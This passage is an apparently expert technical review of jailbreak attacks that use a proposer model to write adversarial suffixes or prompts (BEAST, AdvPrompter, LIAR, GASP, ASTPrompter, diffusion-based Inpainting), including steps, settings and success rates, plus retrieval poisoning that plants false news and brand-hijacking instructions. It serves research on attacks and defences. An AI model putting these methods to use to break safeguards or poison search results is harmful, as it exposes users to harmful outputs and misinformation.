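In the original BEAST, the target itself proposes the tokens, as Sadasivan and colleagues state in their description of the method and their overview figure. Later papers describe it differently. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents a random-search attack called RAILS and lists BEAST at 0% on Llama 2 in its own comparison. It describes BEAST as having "an auxiliary model to propose token substitutions", but the original has no auxiliary model and appends tokens instead of substituting them. *FLRT* (2024), an attack that borrows BEAST's way of proposing tokens, mentions only "a language model".

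Some later versions of BEAST use a second model to propose tokens. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, needed one because most of their targets were classifiers. To build a spam detector, for example, they replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a label. The resulting model can score a suffix by how likely it makes the wrong label, but it can't propose tokens. Howe and colleagues therefore took the proposals from a small base model, meaning one without chat training. They kept seven partial suffixes, tried seven tokens for each and added 25 tokens in all. Success rates rose smoothly as they gave the attack more computing, so the method doesn't depend on the target proposing its own tokens.

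*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) also separates the two roles, with much newer models. It tests whether a chat model shows an unwanted behaviour in a realistic conversation. A larger model, Gemma-4-26B, plays the user and drafts each message. In the version based on BEAST, the same model then proposes suffixes for the message, and the search keeps those that make an example of the unwanted behaviour most likely as the target's reply.

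One experiment used Qwen3.5-4B as the target and searched for replies that encouraged self-harm. A language model rated how strongly each conversation showed this behaviour. The average rating was 23.5% for one ordinary conversation per scenario and 31.7% with the BEAST suffixes. Running eight ordinary conversations and keeping the highest-rated one gave 51.0% in about the same time as the BEAST version.

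This only weakly supports token-by-token search on a 2026 model. The suffixes had some effect, but using the same amount of computing to repeat the conversation had a larger one. The comparison favours the repeated conversations, because the model that gave the final ratings also picked the best of the eight. The search was also narrow, with nine candidates per round, while Sadasivan and colleagues used 225.

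### What changes when the proposer and target are different models

When a separate model proposes tokens, the attacker uses the target only to score finished candidates and no longer needs the target's predictions for the next token in the user's message. The attacker still needs grey-box access to compute the loss, although Howe and colleagues call BEAST black-box.

Using a separate proposer takes some extra computation. Scoring a candidate no longer gives the probabilities for its next token, so the proposer has to run its own forward pass on every partial suffix. With BEAST's usual settings, this adds 15 passes to the 225 that score the candidates, though each extra pass could take a lot of computation if the proposer is large.

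The attacker can also give the proposer instructions that are not in the target's prompt. For example, putting "Write a sentence about France" before the partial suffix would make words such as "Paris" more likely. An attacker could do the same when the target is its own proposer, but BEAST gives it only the conversation.

The search also has to retokenize every candidate for the target, as in Hayase and colleagues' attack, because the proposer's tokens may not match the target's canonical tokenization of the text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) calls a token sequence canonical if the tokenizer itself produces it, unlike other sequences that spell the same characters.

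The suffixes from Nurlanov and colleagues' single-model attacks averaged 20.2 tokens under Llama 2's tokenizer, 22.3 under Qwen's and 27.0 under Baichuan 2's. These suffixes came from random token swaps, and ordinary words would probably change less from one tokenizer to another.

A search that adds one token at a time can go wrong when the proposer and the target split words differently. Suppose the target's tokenizer treats "speaks" as one token, while the proposer writes it as "spe" and then "aks". The search must first decide whether to keep "My teacher spe", which ends in an unfinished word. The loss at that point may be a poor guide to the loss for "My teacher speaks", because completing the word replaces the target's tokens for "spe" with the single token "speaks". If the unfinished version scores badly, the search drops it before the proposer can complete the word.

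A user of a hosted model can send only text, which may not tokenize back into the sequence that the search scored, even when the target proposes its own tokens. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, lists BEAST among the methods that need a check for this. Earlier toolboxes converted only the suffix to text and back, which misses cases where its first or last token merges with the text next to it. *AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation together.

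Across 3,000 GCG runs, the stricter check rejected another 2% of candidates and affected 94% of the runs. Together with other tokenization fixes, it raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The effect on BEAST may be smaller, because a model trained on canonically tokenized text rarely predicts the second half of an oddly split word.

### Adversarial decoding

Zhang and colleagues built adversarial decoding around a separate proposer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The search ranks candidates by a weighted sum of scores, one for each of the attacker's goals, and the attacker can add a goal by writing another scoring function. Each round works as follows:

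1. Give the proposer a short instruction and one of the partial texts, and take its ten likeliest next tokens.
2. Do the same for every other partial text in the beam.
3. Compute every score for every candidate and add them up.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest totals, 30 of them in the retrieval experiments.

The attack always takes the most likely tokens, whereas BEAST draws them at random. In the worked example, "speaks" was the third most likely token after "My teacher", so this attack would try it every time. But it can never try the eleventh most likely token, however well that token would work. Over 30 tokens, the retrieval search scores about 8,500 candidates, close to the number in a full BEAST run. Zhang and colleagues report that one document takes less than two minutes on a single graphics card.

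The total always includes a readability score. Probable tokens don't guarantee sensible text, so the attack asks a language model directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the candidate with the question of whether it is readable, and the score compares the logits of the two possible answers:

$$s_{\text{readable}} = \frac{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}{z_{\text{yes}} + z_{\text{no}}}$$

If the logit for "yes" is 21 and the logit for "no" is 19, the score is 2/40, or 0.05. Softmax would turn the same logits into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Zhang and colleagues tried scoring with probabilities, but these changed too abruptly from one candidate to the next and gave worse results.

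The score depends partly on the general level of the logits, which doesn't measure readability. For example, adding 10 to both logits lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.033 without changing the model's probabilities. The score can still rank candidates usefully if the logit level stays similar across candidates, but a threshold chosen for one model might not suit another.

To check the score, the researchers generated texts at seven score levels from 20 prompts and had GPT-4o and three student volunteers rate them from 0 to 5. The volunteers' average rose from 1.55 at a score of −0.15 to 3.92 at 0.05, then only to 4.22 at 0.15. The attack does not reward scores above 0.05, which fits the volunteers' ratings well. GPT-4o's ratings were lower, averaging 2.10 at 0.05 and 3.55 at 0.15.

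### Poisoning a search system

The main experiments attack retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection and gives the best matches to a language model along with the user's question. The search uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The attacker can add a few documents to the collection, for example by publishing web pages, and wants the system to retrieve them so that they influence its answer.

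For this purpose, the attack adds a second score, the average similarity between the document and a set of questions that users might ask:

$$s_{\text{retrieval}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(E(q), E(d)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $d$ is the whole document and $E$ is the encoder. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attacker needs only the encoder's output vectors, not its weights. An encoder that only produces vectors can't suggest a next word, so the attacker needs another source of tokens.

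In the first experiment, the attacker wanted a chat model to declare that it loved or hated a brand whenever a question mentioned that brand. Zhang and colleagues chose ten brands, including Netflix and Walmart, and took real questions about them from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries. They sorted each brand's questions into groups, usually three, and wrote one document per group. Every document began with a handwritten sentence telling the model what to declare, and the search added 30 tokens to make the document match its group of questions.

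In the second experiment, the researchers tried to get false news stories into the search results. They chose 20 stories and had GPT-4o write 20 questions about each one's topic. They used ten of these questions to build a suffix for each story and the other ten to test whether the system would then retrieve that story.

The table shows how often the attacker's document reached the top five results. For the false stories, the first figure is for the story without a suffix.

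| Encoder | Brand documents | False news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 46.0% | 4.5% → 33.5% |
| GTE | 19.5% | 17.0% → 34.0% |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.5% | 16.5% → 43.0% |

The news experiment is good evidence that the suffixes help with retrieval. It compared each story with itself and used questions that weren't used in the search, although 20 stories are a small sample. It measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a chat model would have repeated the false claims.

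The brand experiment did test the answers. When the five documents given to the chat model included an attack document, the answers contained a declaration of hatred for the brand 76% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 57% with Qwen-2.5-7B and 78% with Gemma-2-9B. The rates for declarations of love were between 83% and 90%. With Contriever as the encoder and Llama as the chat model, the full negative attack would therefore work on about 35% of questions (46% of 76%).

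The proposer's tokens only got the document into the results. The handwritten sentence at the beginning of the document made the model praise or condemn the brand, and the token search did not score that effect. In some cases, a model repeated the phrase about loving the brand and then answered the question in a neutral tone. For Gemma, 82.7% of answers contained the positive phrase, but a sentiment classifier rated only 69.2% of answers as positive.

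Asking GPT-4o for a passage with many mentions of the brand produced text that reached Contriever's top five only 6% of the time, compared with 46% for adversarial decoding. Most of the gain therefore comes from scoring candidates with the encoder, rather than from writing fluent text about the right subject.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted BEAST to the same task. Its documents reached the top five 53.0% of the time with Contriever and 24.0% with GTE-Qwen. Adversarial decoding was 7 points behind with Contriever and practically level with GTE-Qwen, so its readability score lowered retrieval success only slightly, if at all. The BEAST documents repeated the brand name so often that they hardly made sense, and the team found them easy to filter out.

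The researchers also used adversarial decoding for direct attacks on chat models, with the perplexity of the chosen opening as the second score. Lower perplexity is better, so it has to count negatively in the total. The attack succeeded on 73.5% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 66.5% against Qwen-2.5-7B and 72.5% against Vicuna-7B, according to HarmBench's own judge. Part of this success may come from a handwritten template that already tells the model to begin with the chosen opening, and the results don't include the template alone.

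The run against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the same model as proposer and target, as the original BEAST did. It had the highest success rate of the three runs, so an attack can still succeed when a safety-trained model proposes tokens against itself. The three targets differ in too many other ways to show whether using the same model helped.

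## Is it worth training the proposer?

BEAST and adversarial decoding use language models as proposers without changing them. An attacker could instead train the proposer on suffixes that have already worked, so that it proposes working suffixes more often. How much this helps depends on the number of attempts. Suppose an untrained proposer writes a working suffix 5% of the time and training raises that to 30%. With one attempt, training multiplies the success rate by six. With 100 independent attempts, the untrained proposer already succeeds 99.4% of the time, so training can add at most 0.6 percentage points.

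AdvPrompter, an attack from 2024, fine-tunes its proposer against a target model, which takes hours. LIAR, from the same year, does not fine-tune its proposer and relies on many attempts instead.

### How AdvPrompter trains its proposer

Paulus and colleagues start from the base version of Llama-2-7B. They want it to write, for any request $x$, a suffix $q$ with a low value of

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t}\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t} \log p_{\text{base}}(q_t \mid x, q_{<t})$$

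The first sum is the target-prefix loss for the chosen opening $y$, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second is a fluency penalty, which measures how improbable the suffix is under an unmodified copy of Llama 2.

The weights help with token shift. In the earlier example of two eight-token openings with the same average loss, the opening with the improbable first token now scores 4.62 and the other scores 1.59, so the search favors the second, which the target would write.

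The values of $\lambda$, 100 for most targets and 150 for Llama 2, are puzzling. If $\lambda$ multiplies the fluency penalty, as in the formula, fluency outweighs the attack term almost completely, especially for Llama 2, the hardest target. Yet the suffixes against Llama 2 were the least fluent, which would make more sense if $\lambda$ multiplied the attack term in the code.

Training alternates between searching for good suffixes and learning from them:

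1. Take eight of the 312 training requests.
2. For each request, build a suffix token by token. The proposer offers 48 next tokens for each partial suffix, and $\mathcal{L}$ scores the results.
3. After each token, draw four partial suffixes to continue, favouring those with a low $\mathcal{L}$. Stop at 30 tokens.
4. Put the best suffix for each request into a store of 256, which gives priority to suffixes that worked and had a low loss.
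5. Fine-tune the proposer with eight small updates that make the stored suffixes more probable.
6. Continue with the next eight requests, and go through the whole training set ten times.

A full search takes 5,616 loss evaluations per request (48 for the first token and 192 for each of the other 29), compared with 8,775 for BEAST. As the proposer improves, its 48 suggestions include better tokens, so the search finds better suffixes to train on.

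After training, the attacker no longer needs the search. The proposer generates a suffix for a new request in a second or two by ordinary decoding. Training requires the target's probabilities but not its gradients. It does compute gradients through the proposer, which the attacker owns.

A more direct approach is reinforcement learning, in which the proposer writes suffixes and becomes more likely to write those that earn high rewards. Paulus and colleagues tried this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and used the target-prefix loss to set the reward. The proposer found a working suffix when they trained it on a single request, but its success rate against Vicuna-7B did not improve when they trained it on the whole training set.

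They attribute PPO's poor performance to the 32,000 possible tokens at each step and the scarcity of suffixes that work. Another likely reason is that PPO gets one reward for a complete 30-token suffix, whereas the search compares 48 alternatives at every token, which gives much more information about which token helped. Results from a single PPO set-up are weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

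### How well the trained proposer works

The table shows success rates in percent on 104 test requests from AdvBench, judged by checking the responses for refusal phrases. For GCG and AutoDAN, it shows the versions that find one suffix for all requests, because only those can handle a new request without another search.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, ASR@1 | Vicuna-7B, ASR@10 | Llama-2-7B, ASR@1 | Llama-2-7B, ASR@10 |
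|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 33.4 | 87.5 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| AdvPrompter, warm start | 35.6 | 85.6 | 12.5 | 46.1 |
| GCG | 36.7 | 82.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| AutoDAN | 63.2 | 84.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

On Vicuna-7B, a single AdvPrompter suffix did much worse than a single AutoDAN suffix, and AdvPrompter caught up only when it had ten attempts per request. Making ten attempts takes AdvPrompter little compute, while the other two attacks must run a new search for each attempt. AdvPrompter did better on requests it had trained on, where its success rate with one attempt (ASR@1) was 56.7%.

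Training the proposer against Llama 2 without a warm start mostly failed, with ten attempts succeeding on only 7.7% of requests (ASR@10). A warm start raised this to 46.1%. The researchers first ran the search against Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned the proposer on the resulting suffixes, and then trained it against Llama 2. An untrained proposer probably finds too few suffixes that work on Llama 2 to learn much from, and an easier target can supply the first examples.

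Paulus and colleagues also scored some of the replies with StrongREJECT, a judge that uses GPT-4 to rate each reply to a request from 0 to 1. They report that this lowers success rates by 10 to 15% and leaves the order of the attacks unchanged. Most of their figures for AdvPrompter fit that range if it is read as percentage points: ASR@10 fell from 87.5% to 72.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 96.1% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B. But ASR@1 on Mistral-7B fell by 19 points, from 54.3% to 35.1%. AdvPrompter went from ahead of GCG to behind it on that measure, so the order did change. The two judges also measure slightly different things, because only StrongREJECT gives partial credit.

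Another experiment replaced the target's gradient in AutoDAN with the trained proposer as the source of candidate tokens. On 20 requests, this version succeeded about as often as the original AutoDAN or more often, and ran roughly ten times faster. It also tested far fewer candidates per token, so a trained proposer can supply a much shorter list than the gradient without losing the useful tokens. An untrained proposer did worse than AutoDAN in the earlier comparison, which suggests that this advantage comes from the training.

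### Using the prompts to harden the target

A trained proposer can write thousands of attack prompts quickly, which also makes it useful for defence. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts each against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, paired each prompt with a refusal, and fine-tuned the two models on these pairs. On validation requests, ASR@6 fell from 81.8% to 3.8% for Vicuna-7B and from 93.3% to 1.9% for Mistral-7B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by no more than 0.3 points.

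These figures are for an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. When the researchers resumed training AdvPrompter against the hardened models, its success rate recovered to about a third of what it had been against the originals. They didn't try other kinds of attack on the hardened models. Since every training example ended in a refusal, the models may also have started to refuse harmless requests, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal.

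### Sampling without training

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, the published version of their LIAR paper, justify LIAR's repeated sampling from GPT-2 by asking what an ideal proposer would do. It should write suffixes with a high reward $R$, meaning a low target-prefix loss, but stay close to the original proposer $\rho_0$ so that the text remains natural. The ideal proposer $\rho$ therefore maximises

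$$J(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\rho}[R(x,q)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution, $\rho$, is from another, $\rho_0$. It is the average of $\log(\rho/\rho_0)$ over suffixes drawn from $\rho$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The solution is the formula that appeared earlier, $\rho^* = \rho_0\,e^{R/\beta}/Z$. To see why, rearrange it as $\log\rho_0 = \log\rho^* + \log Z - R/\beta$ and substitute this into the KL term. The rewards cancel, which leaves

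$$J(\rho) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\rho$, $J$ increases only when the divergence from $\rho^*$ shrinks, and it is largest when $\rho = \rho^*$.

Suppose GPT-2 could write only three suffixes in the Bonjour example. The table gives invented probabilities and losses for them, and the ideal proposer's probabilities for two values of $\beta$.

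| Suffix | GPT-2's probability | Loss on "Bonjour" | Ideal, $\beta=1$ | Ideal, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 4.02 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.26 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

A smaller $\beta$ moves the ideal proposer further from GPT-2 and towards the suffix that works best. Sampling from it exactly would require computing $Z$, a sum over every possible suffix. Taking the best of $N$ samples is a rough substitute, and increasing $N$ has a similar effect to reducing $\beta$.

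### What LIAR's bound guarantees

Beetham and colleagues also prove a limit on how far this method falls short of the best possible proposer, $\rho_{\text{opt}}$, which maximises the expected reward and ignores fluency:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\text{KL}(\rho_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\rho_0)}{N-1}$$

They conclude that the shortfall approaches zero as $N$ grows. The proof, in their appendix, has three main steps:

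1. Replace the reward with $\log F$, where $F$ is the share of GPT-2's suffixes that have a lower reward. A suffix that beats 99% of the others has an $F$ of 0.99 and a new reward of about −0.01.
2. Use the fact that best-of-$N$ sampling is the ideal proposer for this new reward when $\beta = 1/(N-1)$.
3. Conclude that $\rho_{\text{opt}}$ can't score higher on the new reward minus its KL penalty. Rearranging this and dropping a negative term gives the bound.

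Beetham and colleagues take the second step from another paper, but it also follows from the formula for $\rho^*$. With $\log F$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ becomes $F^{N-1}$, which is the probability that a suffix scores higher than all $N-1$ other samples and is therefore the best of $N$.

The first step changes the theorem's shortfall from a difference in reward to a difference in log rank among GPT-2's own suffixes. The bound can't hold for reward in general, because doubling every reward would double the shortfall in reward and leave the right-hand side unchanged.

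There is a simpler and usually tighter bound in terms of rank. If no two suffixes tie, the best of $N$ samples has an average $\log F$ of exactly $-1/N$. No proposer can average above zero, so the shortfall is at most $1/N$, or 0.01 for 100 samples. The published bound is much looser. If $\rho_{\text{opt}}$ always writes the same 30-token suffix, and GPT-2 gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.1, the divergence is about 69 and the bound for 100 samples is 0.70. If the best suffix contains a token outside the 50 most likely that LIAR lets GPT-2 choose from, the divergence is infinite, and so is the bound.

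The theorem therefore guarantees only that the best of 100 suffixes will probably rank near the top 1% of what GPT-2 writes. Whether a suffix of that rank works depends on the target model. The guarantee is the same for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, but 100 attempts succeeded on 97.1% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 3.9% of requests to Llama-2-7B.

The experiments also use a different reward from the theory. To work with black-box access, LIAR uses only the target's replies and counts a request as a success if a refusal-phrase judge accepts any of them. Sampling more replies therefore gives the judge more chances to accept a failed one. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, 100 failures have a 63% chance of producing a "success". Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is only as good as its judge, and they label one of the accepted replies they print as a false positive.

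### Trained and untrained proposers compared

Beetham and colleagues compare AdvPrompter and LIAR on six targets. AdvPrompter averaged an ASR@1 of 46.0%, an ASR@10 of 73.4% and an ASR@100 of 87.0%, while LIAR averaged 32.7%, 60.0% and 79.5%. The gap was about 13 points for one or ten attempts and 7.5 points for a hundred.

The averages hide large differences between targets, shown here in percent.

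| Target model | AdvPrompter, ASR@10 | LIAR, ASR@10 | AdvPrompter, ASR@100 | LIAR, ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 53.1 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5 | 31.4 | 95.2 | 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 | 73.9 | 100 | 96.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.7 | 2.3 | 28.9 | 3.9 |

At 100 attempts, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B account for nearly all of the gap between AdvPrompter and LIAR. Falcon and Pythia hardly resist any attack, so including them shrinks the average gap. On Llama-2-7B, LIAR succeeded on 9.3% of requests with 1,000 attempts, less than a third of AdvPrompter's rate with 100. AdvPrompter with a warm start, which this comparison leaves out, had reached 46.1% with ten attempts.

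The two attacks also use different proposers, with AdvPrompter fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and LIAR sampling from the much smaller GPT-2. Beetham and colleagues removed this difference in a further experiment by using the base version of Llama-2-7B, without fine-tuning, as LIAR's proposer against Vicuna-7B. LIAR's success rates were 11.6%, 54.8% and 97.0% for one, ten and 100 attempts, compared with 26.9%, 84.6% and 98.1% for AdvPrompter. Training more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt, but raised the rate after 100 attempts by only 1.1 percentage points.

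Training is worthwhile when the attacker has few attempts or the target is hard. Against an easy target with no limit on attempts, sampling does nearly as well without any preparation. Training becomes more valuable when a provider limits or monitors repeated requests, because sampling depends on making many attempts.

The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. AdvPrompter's per-model results average 43.5% for one attempt and 75.7% for ten, but the published averages are 46.0% and 73.4%. LIAR's average includes an ASR@1 of 0.94% on Vicuna-13B, which can't be right because ten attempts can succeed on at most ten times as many requests as one attempt does on average. That would limit ASR@10 to 9.4%, but the reported figure is 31.4%. Another table in the same paper lists the ASR@1 as 10.94%, which would raise LIAR's average from 32.7% to 34.4%.

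A more serious problem is that LIAR's evaluation judges only about the first 30 tokens of each reply, while AdvPrompter's original evaluation used 150. A refusal that comes after the first sentence or two therefore counts as a success for LIAR. When Beetham and colleagues tried 150 tokens with GPT-2 and Vicuna-7B, ASR@100 fell from 96.2% to 87.5%. Most of the AdvPrompter figures are identical to those Paulus and colleagues published, so the two attacks were probably scored on different reply lengths, and training may help more than it appears to.

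### When the suffix changes the request

A suffix can change the meaning of a request without changing its original words. Suppose a model has instructions to keep the location of a surprise party secret, and the request is "Tell me where the surprise party is". A proposer might add "usually held in most families". The model then answers that most people hold such parties at home. This reveals nothing about the secret, but a simple judge counts it as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

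Beetham and colleagues call this prompt drift. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) calls the same loss of intent a "jailbreak tax" and associates it mainly with attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. But adding a suffix can also change the intent. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the suffix turned a request for harmful advice into a request for help in recognising the harm. The target gave advice on prevention, and the refusal-phrase judge counted this as a successful attack.

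Longer suffixes have more room to drift from the original request. When Beetham and colleagues increased the length of GPT-2's suffixes from 8 to 64 tokens, LIAR's ASR@1 against Vicuna-7B rose from 3.7% to 9.1%. ASR@100 peaked at 30 tokens, the length they chose. They warn that drift may explain part of a rise like the one in ASR@1, because their judge ignores the original request. Longer suffixes may also be more effective attacks. This experiment can't separate the two effects, but scoring the same replies with a judge that reads the original request would.

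Drift probably inflates LIAR's results more than AdvPrompter's. AdvPrompter's loss rewards suffixes that make the target open its reply by repeating the request, which helps keep the suffix on the subject. In LIAR, GPT-2 continues the request as if it were text from a web page, and nothing in the experiments penalises a change of subject. Paulus and colleagues checked some of AdvPrompter's results with StrongREJECT, but Beetham and colleagues report no such check for LIAR, so it is unknown how far its 79.5% would fall under one.

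### Choosing which samples to test

Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, combine a trained proposer with a way of sampling that needs fewer queries. Like LIAR, their attack uses only the text of the target's replies. It works in three stages:

1. An uncensored language model writes suffixes for 519 harmful requests, and the proposer trains on three quarters of this collection.
2. For each remaining request, the proposer writes a set of suffixes. Bayesian optimisation chooses which ones to test on the target, and a second language model scores the replies on 21 questions.
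3. The proposer trains on the results, learning to prefer the suffixes that worked best over the others.

Bayesian optimisation finds a good option when only a limited number of tests is practical. Here it represents every suffix as a vector taken from the proposer's internal state. After each test, a statistical model predicts the score of each untested suffix and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method then tests a suffix with either a high predicted score or a very uncertain one.

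The search that Basani and Zhang describe as exploring a continuous space can only return suffixes that the proposer has already written, because it converts each point it picks to the nearest of those suffixes. It therefore can't find a better suffix than LIAR would by testing all of them, although it may find the best one with fewer queries.

The comparison with AdvPrompter depends heavily on the judge. The table shows ASR@10 in percent for the three safety-trained Llama models, on 100 requests unlike those in the training data. GASPEval is the 21-question judge that GASP also uses to guide its search.

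| Target model | Attack | Refusal phrases | StrongREJECT | GASPEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AdvPrompter | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B | GASP | 0 | 31 | 64 |
| Llama-3-8B | AdvPrompter | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | GASP | 1 | 34 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvPrompter | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GASP | 20 | 31 | 68 |

When replies are checked for refusal phrases, AdvPrompter scores slightly higher than GASP on two of the three models, but GASPEval puts GASP far ahead on all three. GASP trains on GASPEval's scores and may exploit its weaknesses, so StrongREJECT is the fairer test, and it also favours GASP, by 18 to 27 points. But on Llama-2-7B, GASP scored 31% under StrongREJECT even though every reply contained a refusal phrase. The model may have refused and then helped anyway in some of those replies, and StrongREJECT may have misjudged others.

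On standard benchmarks, the advantage mostly disappears even with GASPEval as the judge. On HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B, GASP reached 38% with ten attempts and AdvPrompter 39%. On AdvBench, GASP reached 63% and AdvPrompter 51%.

The same results show that a trained proposer can lose most of its benefit on a hard target when the requests change. AdvPrompter was trained on AdvBench requests, and its ASR@10 against Llama-2-7B fell from 51% on AdvBench to 7% on the unfamiliar requests, with the same judge. GASP scored 63% and 64% on the same two sets. Against Mistral-7B, AdvPrompter's drop was smaller, from 95% to 77%. LIAR avoids this dependence on training requests because it doesn't train its proposer.

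### Training on preferences

Training on pairs of better and worse suffixes is the closest any of these attacks comes to successful reinforcement learning. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a somewhat different task. Its targets are base models, which just continue a text. The proposer adds a message to a harmless Reddit conversation, and the target continues the conversation. The attack succeeds if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rates the target's text as unsafe.

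In each round, the proposer writes two messages for the same conversation. Each message gets a reward that combines the safety rating of the target's continuation, the rating of the whole exchange, and the probability the target assigns to the message. The proposer then trains to prefer the message with the higher reward, and the next round uses the improved proposer. This training needs only a ranking of the two messages, so the proposer can learn from a pair even when neither message succeeds.

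With Llama-3.1-8B as both proposer and target, training the proposer raised the share of unsafe continuations from 2.6% to 39.0%. The starting model, target and judge were the same before and after training, so this comparison isolates the effect of training better than the one between AdvPrompter and LIAR. It also measures single attempts, where training helps most. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the untrained proposer would need about 19 attempts to match one attempt by the trained proposer.

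Three features of the experiment may exaggerate the gain. Llama Guard 3 supplied both the training reward and the final rating, so the proposer may have learned to exploit its errors. Hardy and colleagues ran the experiment with only one random seed. They also used base models, which don't refuse, so the result is weak evidence about chat models with safety training.

Hardy and colleagues also report 5.7% for AdvPrompter, but their version only fine-tuned the proposer on its own successful messages. It left out the token-by-token search that supplies AdvPrompter's training examples, so the 5.7% doesn't measure how well the full method works.

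### Diffusion models as proposers

The proposers described so far write from left to right, using only the request and the suffix tokens already written. A diffusion language model instead starts with a text in which some or all tokens are masked and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. An attacker can therefore fix the reply and have the model fill in the prompt.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduced this attack under the name Inpainting. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt $q$ given the wanted reply $y$ is

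$$p(q \mid y) = \frac{p(q)\,p(y \mid q)}{p(y)}$$

This has the same form as LIAR's ideal proposer with $\beta$ equal to 1. The prior $p(q)$ replaces $\rho_0$, and the diffusion model's estimate of $p(y \mid q)$, rather than the target's, replaces $e^{R}$. An attacker can therefore sample from something close to the ideal distribution without training a proposer or querying the target during generation. The prompts will work only if $p(y \mid q)$ is broadly similar for the target and the diffusion model.

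The researchers used the base version of LLaDA-MoE, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, to generate 2,000 prompts for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and a request counted as a success if at least one of its prompts worked. Inpainting succeeded on every request against Phi-4-Mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and on 88% to 100% of requests against three versions of Llama-3-8B with extra training to resist attacks. With 100 prompts per request, it succeeded on 53% of requests against GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

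The figures for open models are hard to interpret because each request got so many attempts. If every request were equally easy, a success rate of 88% would require only about one prompt in 940 to work. If the judge wrongly accepted one failed reply in 1,000, the measured rate would be 86% even if every attempt failed. Such errors probably don't explain the whole result, because an attack that makes random changes to letters and capitals scored only 2% on the hardest of the three resistant models with the same judge. The GPT-5 result is less prone to this problem because it used only 100 attempts, and random changes scored 13% in that test.

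Inpainting also writes the whole prompt instead of keeping the original wording, and forcing the prompt to begin with a fixed text lowered the attack's success. The prompt can therefore drift further from the original request than in a suffix attack, although the judge at least rates the content of the reply.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, made diffusion models worse proposers, apparently because they lost the ability to work backwards from an answer to a prompt. Base models with more pretraining did better against the most resistant targets. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* also reports that training the diffusion model to prefer successful prompts raised the success rate further, much as preference training did for Hardy and colleagues. Training the targets on prompts from a diffusion model made Inpainting much less successful and improved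 their resistance to attacks they hadn't been trained on.

Turbal and colleagues use a diffusion model as a proposer in a search guided by the target. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, resembles GCG without the gradient. It begins with a fully masked prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Choose some positions in the prompt.
2. Mask each one and ask the diffusion model for its likeliest tokens there.
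3. Build a set of candidate prompts from these tokens.
4. Let the diffusion model fill any remaining masks in a single pass, because an ordinary target can't read a text with masks in it.
5. Score the complete candidates with a loss that combines the target-prefix loss with penalties such as one for poor fluency, and continue from the best.

Unlike BEAST or AdvPrompter's search, this method can go back and change an early token while keeping the surrounding text coherent. Turbal and colleagues report the highest success rate among the attacks they compared. They criticise Inpainting for needing many repetitions and giving the attacker too little control over the prompt.

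However, their own search needs the target's probabilities and must be run again for every request. A survey of diffusion attacks, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), argues that later methods must be distinguished from Inpainting because it is now a baseline that takes almost no resources to run. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of target queries and the same judge, and check whether the replies still answer the original request.

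## Does a proposer beat random search?

The case against proposers is that a search over random tokens may succeed as often as a search over a language model's suggestions. If it does, a proposer adds only fluency.

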